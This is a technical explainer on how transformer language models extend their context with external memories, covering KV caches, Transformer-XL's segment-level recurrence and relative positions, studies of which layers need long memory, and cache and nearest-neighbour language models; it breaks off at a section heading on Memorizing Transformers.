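# Transformers with an external memory of cached hidden states

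## What is lost when text runs past a transformer's context window?

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now in use descends from it. Each model can work directly on only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the plain design, text outside the window does not affect the model's predictions.

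An external memory is one way around the limit. A transformer computes internal vectors for every piece of text it processes, and it ordinarily discards them when the text leaves the context window. A model with an external memory stores these vectors and retrieves them later, so it can draw on more text as the document grows. Both the benefit of such a memory and the difficulty of building one depend on how a transformer processes text.

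### Tokens, hidden states and attention

The small pieces are called tokens. A token may be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. For the Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. A hidden state represents little more than the token itself in the lowest layers and includes more of the surrounding text in higher ones. The model uses the latest token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.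 *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classes this as self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the text itself and not from human labels.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. (The rest of the layer works on each token separately.) The layer multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which yields three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the layer compares its query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

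$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of components in a key. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which ensures that the weights are positive and sum to one. When all queries, keys and values are stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the same rule is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, with the scores of later tokens masked out.

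This example uses the three tokens "Marie said she", with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The keys have four components, so $\sqrt{d}=2$. The query of "she" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| said | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| she | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |

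The output for "she" is (0.665, 0.335), and two thirds of it comes from "Marie". If the window shrinks to two tokens, "Marie" falls outside it. The weights of "said" and "she" become 0.269 and 0.731, and the output becomes (0, 1), because only "Marie" contributed to the first component. Softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to one, so the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

A real layer runs several such computations side by side, each with its own matrices. These parallel units are attention heads.

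### What it costs to read everything

A window as long as the text would solve this problem, but the computation grows quickly with length. Attention computes one score for the first token, two for the second, and so on, which makes $N(N+1)/2$ scores for $N$ tokens. Three tokens need 6, a thousand need about half a million, and a million need about 500 billion, in every head of every layer. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of scores. This quadratic growth occurs during prefill, when the model reads the text it has received.

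In the decoding phase that follows, the model produces new tokens one at a time. Each token attends only backwards, so the hidden states, keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new ones arrive. The model can therefore compute the keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. At each decoding step, it computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every key in it.

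Caching keys and values avoids recomputing them, but the model still has to read all of them for each new token. After a million-token prompt, generating a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes over a million stored keys and values, or about a billion key reads per head in each layer. The cache also grows with every token and has to fit in the processor's memory alongside the model's weights. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a survey of the architecture, describes this arrangement as a "memory bank" of past information and notes that a variable-length bank becomes infeasible for extremely long sequences, so designers commonly use a fixed length.

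An ordinary KV cache saves computation on text already in the context window but does not extend the window. Providers of language models can keep a prompt's cache between requests, so a customer who sends the same long document twice does not pay for full prefill twice. Prices give a rough idea of the savings. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million tokens read from the cache cost $0.20, a fortieth as much. But cached tokens still take up room in the window, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

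### Windows in 2026

The largest commercial windows now hold about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which the model's output can take up to 128,000. The model's successor, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has a window of the same size and accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a million tokens for that model, released in September. Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, according to AI Toolbox, a website that tracks such limits. By Google's ratio of tokens to words, a million tokens is between 600,000 and 800,000 English words.

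The window a user gets can be much smaller than the model's maximum. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens for Gemini app users without a paid plan. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for several models that have a million through the API, and 200,000, or about 500 pages, for older models.

The amount of text in a token also varies. *Effective Context in Transformers* (2026) proves that rewriting text in finer symbols can raise the lowest loss any model could reach with a window of a given size. The rewriting discards no information, but the window then covers less of the original text. A model that reads single characters needs a window about four times as long as Gemini's to cover the same English page. Conversely, grouping symbols into tokens extended the context that a fixed window supplied on an artificial binary source in which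 each symbol depends on the previous twelve.

The software around the model determines what happens to text that does not fit. Anthropic's API returns an error if the prompt is longer than the window. Chat applications can drop the oldest text first. For long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which the server replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary uses few tokens, but whoever writes it has to decide what matters before seeing the later questions.

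### Sliding windows and separate segments

Inside the model, there are two simple ways to push a long text through a short window, and they lose different things.

One option is to slide the window, so that in every layer each token attends only to the most recent $n$ tokens. A token can't attend directly to anything further back, but it can still get information from there through the tokens in between. If "said" attended to "Marie" in the first layer, the hidden state of "said" may contain something about Marie, and "she" can get that information by attending to "said" in the second layer. *Introduction to Transformers* shows that two stacked attention layers together span $2n-1$ tokens. By the same count, $\ell$ layers span $\ell(n-1)+1$, so thirty layers with a window of 4,000 span about 120,000 tokens. This upper limit is generous, because a fact at the far edge has to be passed along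 thirty times through vectors that also carry other information. The model also has to keep the states it computed while the older text was in view. If the software drops the old text and recomputes everything from the tokens that remain, the model can use only the last $n$ tokens.

The other way is to cut the text into fixed-length segments and process each one separately. This was long the standard for training because, as *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains, articles differ in length and the quadratic cost makes it impractical to encode the long ones whole. No information passes between segments. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identified two resulting losses. The first is that text before the start of a segment can't affect predictions within it, and in the character-level models the paper set out to improve, a segment was a few hundred characters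 long.

The second loss is called context fragmentation. Text is cut into segments without regard for sentences or other natural boundaries, and the first tokens after a cut have almost no context. If a cut falls after "would" in "Marie said she would leave before the rain", the model has to predict "leave" without seeing the four useful words before it. In a segment of 512 tokens, the average token has about 256 predecessors in view, half of what the window could hold. This harms training as well as prediction, because the model spends part of its training predicting tokens without the context it needs.

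Measuring the damage takes a unit, and the usual one is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only between models tested on the same text split into the same tokens.

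Dai and colleagues used this measure to separate fragmentation from the loss of distant text. They trained a 20-layer model of about 300 million parameters on One Billion Word, a dataset of shuffled sentences with no long-range connections to exploit. Perplexity was 25.2 when the model had access to the stored hidden states of earlier segments and 27.1 when it did not, which means the stored states raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 7.5%. Since neighbouring sentences were unrelated, most of that gain presumably came from sentences that a segment boundary had cut in two. Even a short memory is therefore useful, apart from any benefit of remembering distant text.

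A model without memory can avoid fragmentation at test time by predicting one token, shifting the segment along by one position, and processing the whole segment again from scratch. Every prediction then has a full window of context, but almost all of the computation repeats the previous step. Dai and colleagues compared this procedure with their Transformer-XL, which reuses the hidden states of earlier segments. The procedure was 363 times slower per token with an attention length of 800 tokens, and 1,874 times slower with 3,800.

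### Why an old state does not simply fit in a new place

Given those figures, keeping the old states seems natural, but whether they remain usable depends on how the transformer adds information about position. The attention formula above ignores word order, so swapping "Marie" and "said", along with their keys and values, leaves the output for "she" unchanged. Masking out later tokens gives a stack of layers some indirect information about order, but transformers generally add explicit information about position as well.

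Absolute encoding gives each position in a segment its own vector and adds that vector to the token's embedding at the input layer. The numbering restarts at one in every segment. If the third token of a new segment attends to the stored third token of the previous one, both carry the same position vector, so the encoding doesn't show that they are a full segment apart. Dai and colleagues identified this ambiguity as the obstacle to reusing states. Numbering straight through the document would avoid it, but the numbers would soon exceed those used in training. Subtracting the old position from a stored state afterwards doesn't work either, because the layers have already mixed it with everything else.

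Relative encoding leaves the position out of the token and puts the distance into the comparison. In its simplest form the score becomes

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+b_{i-j}$$

where $b_{i-j}$ is a number that depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. A stored key carries no place number of its own, and the model supplies the right distance whenever a new query meets it. Transformer-XL uses a richer version, in which the effect of distance also depends on the content of the query.

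Rotary encoding, common in recent models, reaches a similar result by turning vectors. It rotates each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. Writing $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$,

$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k)=q\cdot R_{j-i}\,k$$

so the score depends on the difference between the positions and not on the positions themselves. At one degree per position, a query at place 10 meets a key at place 7 with a difference of three degrees, and so does a query at place 1,010 with a key at place 1,007. (In practice different pairs of components turn at different speeds.) If the cache holds keys that have already been through the rotation, software can move one from place 7 to place 507 exactly, by turning it a further 500 degrees.

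Two problems remain even if the angle is corrected perfectly. First, a distance far greater than any in training may produce attention scores the model hasn't learned to handle. Second, above the first layer, a hidden state already contains the results of attention to the text that originally preceded it. This is desirable when the memory comes from the same document, because that text is still part of the context. But if a passage's states are moved to follow a different text, they still reflect their original context, and rotating them doesn't change that.

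### Three meanings of "unbounded context"

Descriptions of long-context models often promise unbounded or infinite context, and the phrase can refer to three different properties.

The weakest standard for handling long text is that the model can read text of any length without running out of memory. A transformer that processes each segment separately and keeps nothing from earlier ones meets this standard, but it can't connect sentences in different segments.

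A transformer's receptive field is the farthest distance from which information could reach a prediction, whether or not any does. Processing text in separate segments limits the receptive field to one segment, and a sliding window limits it to the distance over which the layers can relay information. With a memory that never discards anything, information from any distance could reach a prediction, but a real memory has a finite size and must eventually discard something.

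The third property is that the model uses the distant information to improve its predictions or answers. The second property does not guarantee this. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the standard language models before transformers, carry a running summary of everything they have read, so their receptive field has no fixed limit. Yet Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2018, as Dai and colleagues report, that such models used about 200 words of context on average. There is a similar gap in today's million-token windows. Attention can reach every token directly, but Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot.

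## How does a model reuse the hidden states of earlier segments?

Transformer-XL processes a long text in segments. It keeps the hidden states of the segment it has just finished, and every layer can attend to them while the model processes the next one. Dai and colleagues named this technique segment-level recurrence. The model stores all the states from the recent past and discards the oldest when space runs out, without searching its memory or selecting what goes into it.

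### From one segment to the next

Suppose the model has just processed segment $\tau$, which has $L$ tokens. Every layer has produced $L$ hidden states, and the model saves them all. Write $h^{n}_{\tau}$ for the states of layer $n$, with layer 0 standing for the token embeddings. To compute layer $n$ for the next segment, the model places the saved states of the layer below in front of the new ones:

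$$\tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}=\big[\,\text{SG}(h^{\,n-1}_{\tau})\;;\;h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}\,\big]$$

It then computes queries for the new tokens only, and keys and values for old and new tokens alike:

$$q=h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}W_q^\top,\qquad k=\tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}W_k^\top,\qquad v=\tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}W_v^\top$$

The rest of the layer works as usual. Each new token compares its query with the keys of all the cached tokens and of the new tokens up to and including itself. The cached tokens need no queries, because the model has already made its predictions at those positions. Unlike a KV cache, this memory holds hidden states, so the layer multiplies them by its key and value matrices again for each new segment.

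SG stands for stop-gradient, and it matters only in training. To train on a segment, the software computes the loss, then works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight should change. This backward pass needs the intermediate results of everything it passes through, so extending it across all earlier segments would take more processor memory with each new segment. The stop-gradient avoids this by treating the stored states as constants. Training still adjusts the key and value matrices that the current segment applies to them. But no gradient reaches the computation that produced the stored states, so training never directly adjusts a layer to store information that is useful only in a later segment.

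The memory can span more than one segment. Dai and colleagues made it as long as a segment in training and several times longer in testing. On WikiText-103, a collection of 28,000 Wikipedia articles averaging 3,600 tokens, they trained with an attention length of 384 tokens and tested with 1,600. With $L$ new tokens and $M$ stored ones, a layer computes about $L(L+M)$ scores per segment, whereas reprocessing all $L+M$ tokens would require about $(L+M)^2$. For 384 new tokens and 2,304 stored ones, the memory reduces the number of scores to about a seventh.

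### The four-term position score

Stored states are useful only if the model can tell how old they are, which absolute positions prevent because the numbering restarts in every segment. The damage is easiest to see in the attention score. In the first layer, each token's input is the sum of an embedding $E$ and a position vector $U$, so the comparison of token $i$ with token $j$ multiplies out into four terms. Dai and colleagues kept the four terms but replaced the position vectors:

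| Term | Absolute positions | Transformer-XL | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | $E_i^\top W_q^\top W_k E_j$ | $E_i^\top W_q^\top W_{k,E}\, E_j$ | How well the contents match |
| (b) | $E_i^\top W_q^\top W_k U_j$ | $E_i^\top W_q^\top W_{k,R}\, R_{i-j}$ | How much this query favours this distance |
| (c) | $U_i^\top W_q^\top W_k E_j$ | $u^\top W_{k,E}\, E_j$ | How much weight the key's content gets from any query |
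| (d) | $U_i^\top W_q^\top W_k U_j$ | $v^\top W_{k,R}\, R_{i-j}$ | How much any query favours this distance |

In the absolute version, terms (b) and (d) are equal for two tokens a full segment apart, because both tokens have the same $U_j$. Transformer-XL replaces $U_j$ with $R_{i-j}$, a vector that depends only on the distance between positions $i$ and $j$. The querying token's own position no longer matters, so two learned vectors, $u$ and $v$, replace $U_i^\top W_q^\top$ at every position. Content and distance also have separate key matrices. In higher layers, hidden states replace the embeddings.

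The model computes the vectors $R$ from sine and cosine waves of fixed frequencies, as the original transformer did for its position vectors, instead of learning them. The vectors therefore exist even for distances that never occurred in training, which turned out to be important for a memory that grows at test time. Dai and colleagues also tried an earlier relative encoding by Shaw and colleagues, which has only terms (a) and (b) and learns its distance vectors. That version did not improve with a longer attention length at test time.

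### How far the stored states reach

A stored state already contains information from the segment before it, so the receptive field extends beyond the memory. Take a model with three layers, segments of four tokens and a memory of one segment. When it reads tokens 13 to 16, the memory holds only tokens 9 to 12. Information from token 1 can still arrive by this route:

| Tokens being processed | Layer | Stored states it attends to |
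|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 1 | Embeddings of tokens 1–4 |
| 9–12 | 2 | Layer-1 states of tokens 5–8 |
| 13–16 | 3 | Layer-2 states of tokens 9–12 |

Token 13 can draw on text 12 tokens back, which is three layers times four tokens. Information moves up one layer each time it crosses into a new segment, so the number of layers limits how far it can travel. An LSTM passes its state along within the same layer, so it has no such limit. With 16 layers and a memory of 640 tokens, a size Dai and colleagues used on WikiText-103, the limit is about 10,000 tokens.

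This is a generous upper bound, as it was for sliding windows, which relay information in the same way. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach of stacked windows is proportional to the window size, whatever the number of layers. Information is diluted at each step, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make it decay exponentially. An experiment in *INTRA* (2026), which proposes a form of sparse attention, also suggests that the effective reach is shorter than the bound. A model with windows of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers could in principle relay information across about 131,000 tokens. It scored 1.000 on needle tests in texts of 4,000 tokens, but only 0.111 in texts of 32,000.

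### What the recurrence contributed

The largest Transformer-XL lowered the best published perplexity on WikiText-103 from 20.5 to 18.3. It differed from earlier models in several ways, so the controlled comparisons are more informative. Dai and colleagues trained 128-million-parameter models on segments of 128 tokens, with and without the recurrence, and tested each at its training length and at the attention length that worked best for it.

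| Positions | Recurrence | Perplexity at training length | Best perplexity | Attention length at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL's | Yes | 27.02 | 26.77 | 500 |
| Shaw and colleagues' | Yes | 27.94 | 27.94 | 256 |
| Transformer-XL's | No | 29.59 | 29.02 | 260 |
| Absolute | No | 31.16 | 31.16 | 120 |

(They trained the absolute-position model on the second half of each segment only, because absolute positions worked poorly otherwise.)

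On WikiText-103, adding recurrence with everything else equal lowered perplexity from 29.59 to 27.02, raising the typical probability of the correct token by about 9.5%. With segments of only 128 tokens, a good part of this gain probably came from fixing fragmentation rather than from using distant text. Recurrence also brought a gain of about 7.5% on One Billion Word, where the sentences are shuffled and the benefit came from fixing fragmentation. The models and datasets differ, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other.

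Recurrence also takes up GPU memory that could be used for longer segments. Dai and colleagues tested 176-token segments in the model without recurrence, so that both models used the same amount of memory. The model without recurrence had a perplexity of 28.43 at training length. With memory use equal, a little over half of the original gain from recurrence remained.

*TRAMS* (2023), a later paper by other researchers that proposes a way of selecting which stored states to attend to, compares Transformer-XL with a transformer that differs only in having no memory. On WikiText-103, it reports a perplexity of 24.17 for Transformer-XL and 29.14 for the transformer without memory. On enwik8, 100 million bytes of raw Wikipedia text, they scored 1.215 and 1.240 bits per character. Bits per character is the average loss per character in binary digits, so a model that is always choosing between two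 equally likely characters scores 1.

### Relative effective context length

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much of the receptive field a model uses by finding the longest context at which adding more text still improved predictions by some threshold. Dai and colleagues objected that this measure penalises good models, because a model that already predicts well from a short context has less room to improve with a longer one. They instead proposed relative effective context length, which compares all the models in a group with a shared baseline.

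Let $\ell_i(c,t)$ be the loss of model $i$ on token $t$ when it can use the previous $c$ tokens. The baseline $b(c,t)$ is the lowest such loss that any model in the group achieves. For a longer context $c'$, the measure averages

$$f_i(c,c')=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\min\big(b(c,t),\,\ell_i(c',t)\big),\qquad \text{gain}=1-\frac{\exp f_i(c,c')}{\exp f_i(c,c)}$$

so the longer context counts only on tokens where it beats the best short-context prediction. The set $T$ contains the tokens with the highest baseline loss, for example the hardest tenth. The procedure lengthens the context one step at a time and stops when a step yields a gain of less than 1%. If one step lowers the perplexity on these tokens from 50 to 49.4, a gain of 1.2%, the procedure goes on. A fall from 50 to 49.7 would end it.

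On the hardest tenth of tokens, a Transformer-XL with 151 million parameters had a relative effective context length of 900 words, compared with 500 for the best recurrent network in its group and 400 for an LSTM. Over all tokens, the three figures were 700, 300 and 200. In a second group, a Transformer-XL with 128 million parameters reached 700 on the hardest tenth. It reached 300 without recurrence, and the plain transformer reached 128. The paper's headline figure of "80% longer" than recurrent networks compares 900 with 500 in the first group, while "450% longer" than transformers compares 700 with 128 in the second. The plain transformer's segments were 128 tokens long, so it could hardly have done better.

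Nine hundred words is far less than the 10,000 or so tokens that a 16-layer model with a memory of 640 could reach in principle. The procedure stops at the first step that gains less than 1%, so it would miss any smaller improvements from context beyond 900 words.

### The 1,874-fold speedup

Dai and colleagues found that Transformer-XL was 1,874 times as fast at test time as a model that recomputes its entire window for every token it predicts.

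The baseline has to recompute hidden states because it uses absolute positions. When the window moves forward by one token, every token in it gets a new position number, so the states computed under the old numbers can't be reused. *MicroNet for Efficient Language Modeling* (2020) explains that a transformer with absolute positions must reprocess the full context to keep the context size fixed, while Transformer-XL processes only one token.

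The figure therefore reflects the extra computation needed to give every prediction a full window under absolute positions. An evaluation that moved the window forward by half its length each time would process most tokens only twice, and every prediction after the first window would still have at least half a window of context. Current models also avoid recomputation by keeping a KV cache, so the figure does not describe an advantage over them.

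### Which layers need the long memory?

Transformer-XL stores a separate set of states for every layer. Its largest enwik8 model had 24 layers, a memory of 3,800 tokens and 1,024 numbers per state. According to Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, these states take up 356 megabytes, while the average article takes up 8 kilobytes. The Compressive Transformer reduces this memory by compressing old states, whereas Rae and Razavi asked whether every layer needs a long memory.

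Rae and Razavi trained 24-layer Transformer-XLs on enwik8, giving some layers a long memory of 2,304 tokens, extended to 6,000 for testing, and the rest a short memory of 128. They varied the number of long-memory layers from none to all 24 and placed them at the bottom of the stack, at the top, or at equal intervals. Memory length doesn't affect the number of parameters, so all the models had 277 million and differed only in how far each layer could attend.

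On enwik8, the model scored 0.9846 bits per character with long memory in all 24 layers. With four long-memory layers at equal intervals it scored 0.9916, less than 1% worse, and with twelve it matched the full model or did slightly better. Placement mattered more than number, since during training a model with long memory in its twelve lowest layers did worse than one with a single long memory in its final layer. Four long-memory layers in the middle scored 1.01, worse than four spread out or four at the top. On WikiText-103, where the full 18-layer model had a perplexity of 18.3, three long-memory layers gave 18.4 when spread out, 18.6 at the top and 20.1 at the bottom. Rae and Razavi trained each enwik8 configuration only once, so the smallest differences may be noise, but models with long memory in only the lowest layers did much worse on both datasets.

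Rae and Razavi's proposed explanation is that a model has to build representations from nearby text before it can make good use of distant text. In enwik8, for example, the tokens are characters, so a low layer that searches thousands of stored characters for an "M" will find many. Once lower layers have combined the characters of "Marie" into a name, a higher layer can search for earlier mentions of Marie. Rae and Razavi did not test this hypothesis separately, but they cited supporting evidence from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who let each attention head learn its own span and found that lower layers learned shorter ones.

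Dai and colleagues had interpreted the lowest layer differently. In the first layer of their 16-layer model, one head spread its attention almost evenly over all 640 stored tokens, and they suggested that low layers need to screen the whole memory to guide the attention of higher layers. But nearly even attention produces little more than an average of everything stored, which carries almost no information about any particular token. The screening explanation is also hard to reconcile with the placement experiments, in which models with long memory only in their higher layers did well.

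Fewer long memories also made training cheaper on the 24-layer enwik8 model:

| Layers with long memory | Time per token (microseconds) | Peak activation memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 155 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 191 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 273 | 2.8 |
| All 24 | 405 | 3.4 |

Keeping a long memory in four layers instead of all 24 cut the space to a third and the time to less than half. Rae and Razavi then varied the short memory in the other 20 layers between 32 and 2,048 tokens. The best length was around 512, which gave 0.974 bits per character and beat the model with long memory in every layer. Increasing the length beyond 512 made the model slower and its predictions worse.

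### Local and global layers in later models

Many recent open models similarly limit long-range attention to a few layers, called global layers, which attend to the whole context. Their other layers use sliding-window attention. These models don't cache segments with a stop-gradient as Transformer-XL does, but their designs also depend on which layers need distant states. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five local layers for every global one, with a local layer first and windows of 1,024 tokens. Gemma 4 31B has 50 local layers and 10 global ones, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). In both cases one layer in six is global, the same proportion as Rae and Razavi's four in 24. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a higher proportion of global layers, alternating them with local ones, as *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) notes.

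Google DeepMind found that perplexity hardly changed even with seven local layers per global one. But average perplexity is a weak test of long-context ability, since nearby text is enough to predict most tokens. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that alternated full attention with various layers that need less computation. The models had almost the same ordinary loss, but early in training they differed greatly on a variant of perplexity designed to track long-context ability.

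The designs differ more on needle tests. When *INTRA* kept full attention in four of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and gave the rest short windows, the model's average score was 1.000. With short windows in those four layers too, it was 0.028. A few layers with full attention are therefore enough for this task.

Qiao and colleagues also tested which layers use distant text. At test time, they limited one kind of layer at a time to a reach of about 2,000 tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers badly damaged long-context prediction, while restricting the more efficient layers made little difference. They then trained a simple classifier to identify a planted fact from the hidden states at each layer. Its accuracy rose almost exclusively at full-attention layers in the middle of the stack. This fits Rae and Razavi's finding that the lowest layers gain little from distant text, but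 not their poor result for long memory in the middle layers. The difference may arise because retrieving a planted fact is a different task from predicting the next character of an encyclopedia.

Models trained with full attention in every layer develop some of this specialisation by themselves. According to *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), many of their heads come to handle only local context, and a small number carry the long-range connections. Choosing the right layers is therefore critical when converting a trained model. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restricted 27 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B to windows during prompt processing, without retraining the model. An automated research system designed and ran the study, and the human authors reviewed it.

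On questions about long conversations, the unmodified model scored 73.0%. Keeping full attention in every fourth layer gave 54.2%. Keeping it in the nine layers where removing it most increased the error on answers gave 64.6%, while keeping it in nine layers chosen by an earlier rule of thumb gave 38.2%. Five of the best nine were between layers 9 and 15, but layers 1 and 3 were also among them, so full attention in the lowest layers can matter too. Equal spacing worked well for Rae and Razavi, probably because their models trained with it from the start and could adapt.

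Other studies have also found harm from overlong local memories. Qiao and colleagues compared windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens and found that the heads that retrieve distant information formed later with larger windows. A large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts less pressure on the global layers to learn retrieval. The gap shrank with more training. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports a similar effect in models that combine windows with recurrent layers. The same mechanism could explain why Rae and Razavi's models got worse beyond 512 tokens, though nobody has tested this.

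Rae and Razavi's results also suggest using the storage for a longer memory in a single layer. The space that holds 2,304 states in each of 24 layers could hold 55,296 in one. In their experiments, performance dropped clearly when only one layer had a long memory of the usual length, but Memorizing Transformers, a design from 2022, gives one layer a much longer memory and has it attend only to the best matches.

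## How can one layer search a memory of many thousands of past tokens?

Transformer-XL attends to everything in its memory, so a longer memory requires computing more attention scores for every new token. A layer could instead search a very large memory for the few stored tokens that best match each query. Researchers first tried such searches outside the layers and used the results only to adjust the model's final prediction.

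### Memories that act on the output

A word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers and 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia as a whole. As an LSTM reads a document, their continuous cache stores a pair for every position: the hidden state $h_i$ and the word $x_{i+1}$ that came next. To predict a new word, the cache compares the current hidden state with all the stored ones and favours the words that followed the closest matches:

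$$p_{\text{cache}}(w)\propto\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{1}[x_{i+1}=w]\,\exp(\theta\,h_t\cdot h_i)$$

The number $\theta$ controls how strongly close matches count. At zero, the cache just counts how often each word has appeared. A second number, $\lambda$, mixes the cache's prediction with the model's own:

$$p(w)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(w)+\lambda\,p_{\text{cache}}(w)$$

If the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.01, the cache gives it 0.30 and the cache's weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, the final probability is 0.039. The model needs no further training to use the cache. A cache of 2,000 words lowered an LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 48.7 to 40.8.

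A fixed $\lambda$ gives the cache the same influence whether or not it contains anything useful. Grave and colleagues tested such a cache on LAMBADA, a dataset of passages from novels in which the model must predict the last word. In the development set, where that word appears earlier in more than 83% of the passages, the cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, where it does so in only 14%, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. They suggested letting $\lambda$ depend on the text so far.

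In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) stored every hidden state the model had computed, up to millions, and used an approximate search to find the 1,024 nearest to the current one. They trained an LSTM on news from 2007 and tested it on news from 2011. The unbounded cache lowered perplexity from 268.8 to 214.3, while a cache of recent words lowered it only to 265.2. The smaller cache helped little because the sentences in this dataset were in random order, so recent words provided little useful information.

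The kNN language model fills the store with training data instead of the current document. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer over its training set, WikiText-103, and saved an entry for each of the 103 million tokens. Each key was a vector of 1,024 numbers from the final layer that represented the preceding text, and each value was the next token. At test time the model retrieves the 1,024 nearest keys, applies softmax to their negative squared distances, and mixes the result into its prediction with the same formula as before. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12.

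Khandelwal and colleagues also tried the continuous cache on this transformer. Perplexity fell by only 2%, to 18.27, compared with 16% for the LSTM. They suggest the gain was small because attention can already learn to copy words from recent text.

Later work found that the kNN model's lower perplexity was a partly misleading measure of what the store contributes. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without retrieval by combining predictions from two internal vectors of the same model. In tests on 22 datasets, *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) found gains on tasks that depend on recalling facts but poor results on tasks that require reasoning. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) found that the store made predictions of rare tokens worse, although Khandelwal and colleagues had thought it most helpful for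 rare patterns such as names.

### From the output into a layer

A memory at the output can only raise the probability of words that followed similar text before. Suppose a paper proves Lemma 4 and uses it thirty pages later. The memory can help the model write "Lemma 4" again, but it can't supply the lemma's content for the next step of the proof.

If a layer attends to the memory instead, it receives value vectors, which the layers above can combine with everything else in the text. The search is also more flexible, because training can adjust an attention head's query matrix to retrieve something quite different from the current text, such as the definition of a symbol. An output cache compares hidden states directly, so it retrieves earlier passages that resemble the current one. Xiao and Zhu describe both approaches as ways of giving a language model an external memory.

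Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong (2021), in *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models*, took an intermediate step. Their model, SPALM, retrieves next tokens from a store of training data, as the kNN language model does, but turns them into a single vector $m_t$ and mixes that with the final hidden state $h_t$:

$$z_t=(1-g_t)\,m_t+g_t\,h_t,\qquad g_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $w$ is a learned vector. The gate $g_t$ depends on the context, so the model can rely on the store for some tokens and ignore it for others. This resolves the objection to a fixed $\lambda$, but the benefit was hard to see on WikiText-103. Among models with 142 million parameters and a short-term memory of 512 tokens, perplexity was 19.6 for Transformer-XL, 18.8 for SPALM and 18.5 for the kNN language model. Mixing the kNN predictions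 into SPALM's gave 18.0.

In *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), Wu, Rabe and colleagues moved the search inside the model. One attention layer reads a memory of keys and values from the current document.

### One training step of a Memorizing Transformer

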